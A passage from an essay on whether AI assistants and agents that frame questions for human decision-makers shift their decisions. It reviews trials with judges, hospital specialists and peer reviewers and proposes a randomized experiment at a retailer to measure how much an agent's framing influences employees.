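People can use an AI assistant and still take the first step in a decision themselves. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. One group received a language-model assistant and training in its use, another received the assistant and a general course on law and technology, and the third received only the course. Nearly 60 percent of the judges' prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already reached a conclusion and wanted help with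 the text. In another fifth, the judge delegated something more substantial, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order with little input. Training in the tool's use shifted judges toward using it for tasks they had already defined.

Even a request for information delegates part of the work to the assistant, which chooses ten passages from a collection of about 129,000 documents. Districts with more trained judges resolved more cases without a rise in the rate of appeals. This is evidence about productivity, but it doesn't show whether the assistant changed who won.

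The best evidence against the worry about initiation comes from a trial in two Chinese hospitals. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that interviewed patients, suggested diagnoses and tests, and wrote a report for the specialist. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists, who spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations with patients who had used the chatbot on their own were 29 percent shorter than consultations without it. The chatbot's framing does not appear to have steered the specialists. The researchers could barely do better than chance at telling the notes of patients who had used the chatbot from those of patients who had not, and they found no significant difference in the recorded histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatments.

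This test looks for a consistent pattern across many notes, so it could miss changes that went in different directions for different patients, as they did in Dane County's bail decisions. The specialists' opinions also suggest some influence. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found the chatbot useful for their decisions, and 63 of those named its suggested diagnoses among its most valuable features. More importantly, every specialist then met the patient and could ask questions the chatbot hadn't, whereas the furniture retailer's supervisor relied on the summary alone. The trial is therefore reassuring about reviewers who have their own access to the facts, but it provides little evidence about reviewers without that access.

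### An experiment that would settle the question

A retailer could test whether the older evidence from prediction tools applies to agents by randomly assigning each complaint to one of three arrangements. In the first, an employee reads the customer's message and decides without AI. In the second, the employee reads the message and writes the question, and an agent recommends a remedy. In the third, the agent frames the question itself, gathers the evidence and gives the employee a summary with its recommendation. The last two would use the same model and the same list of remedies, so they would differ mainly in who frames the question.

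As in Dane County, the retailer would produce the third arrangement's recommendation for every complaint, even when nobody saw it. Suppose employees' decisions match that recommendation 60 percent of the time without AI, 70 percent when they write the question, and 85 percent when the agent writes it. Getting an answer to their own question would account for 10 points of influence, and letting the agent frame the question would account for another 15. The retailer would need about 1,200 complaints in each arrangement to detect a 5-point gap reliably, and more if employees differ widely.

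Even if decisions matched across the arrangements, everyone could have overlooked the same problem. A panel that doesn't know which arrangement handled a complaint should therefore read the customer's original message, list every problem she raised and check which ones the decision addressed. Employees would also note any fact they used that was not in the files. If such facts changed fewer decisions under the third arrangement, the agent's framing would be displacing employees' private information. Repeat complaints and product returns over the next six months would help show whether the decisions were good.

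Two more lotteries would test the findings about liability and escalation. The retailer could promise a random half of its employees that it would not blame them for following the agent, and see whether they followed it more than the other half did. It could also send people a random tenth of the complaints that the agent would have closed alone, and count how many they would have resolved differently.

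Randomizing both people and cases is practical. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports an experiment that did this at a large machine-learning conference. It assigned 1,008 reviewers to a conservative policy on AI use and 912 to a permissive one, then compared reviews of the same 940 papers. The retailer's trial should last at least a year, because employees may come to trust the agent more or learn where it fails. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) gives recommendations for designing such experiments.

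If the second and third arrangements gave similar results throughout, the retailer could apply the older evidence to its agent with some confidence. A large gap would mean studies of risk scores understate the authority of an agent that frames its own questions. Contracts have no short list of remedies to match, so they would need a separate trial. Lawyers could score each finished draft against a checklist agreed in advance, much as *First, do NOHARM* (2025) used experts' criteria to score treatment plans that 101 physicians wrote in their own words.
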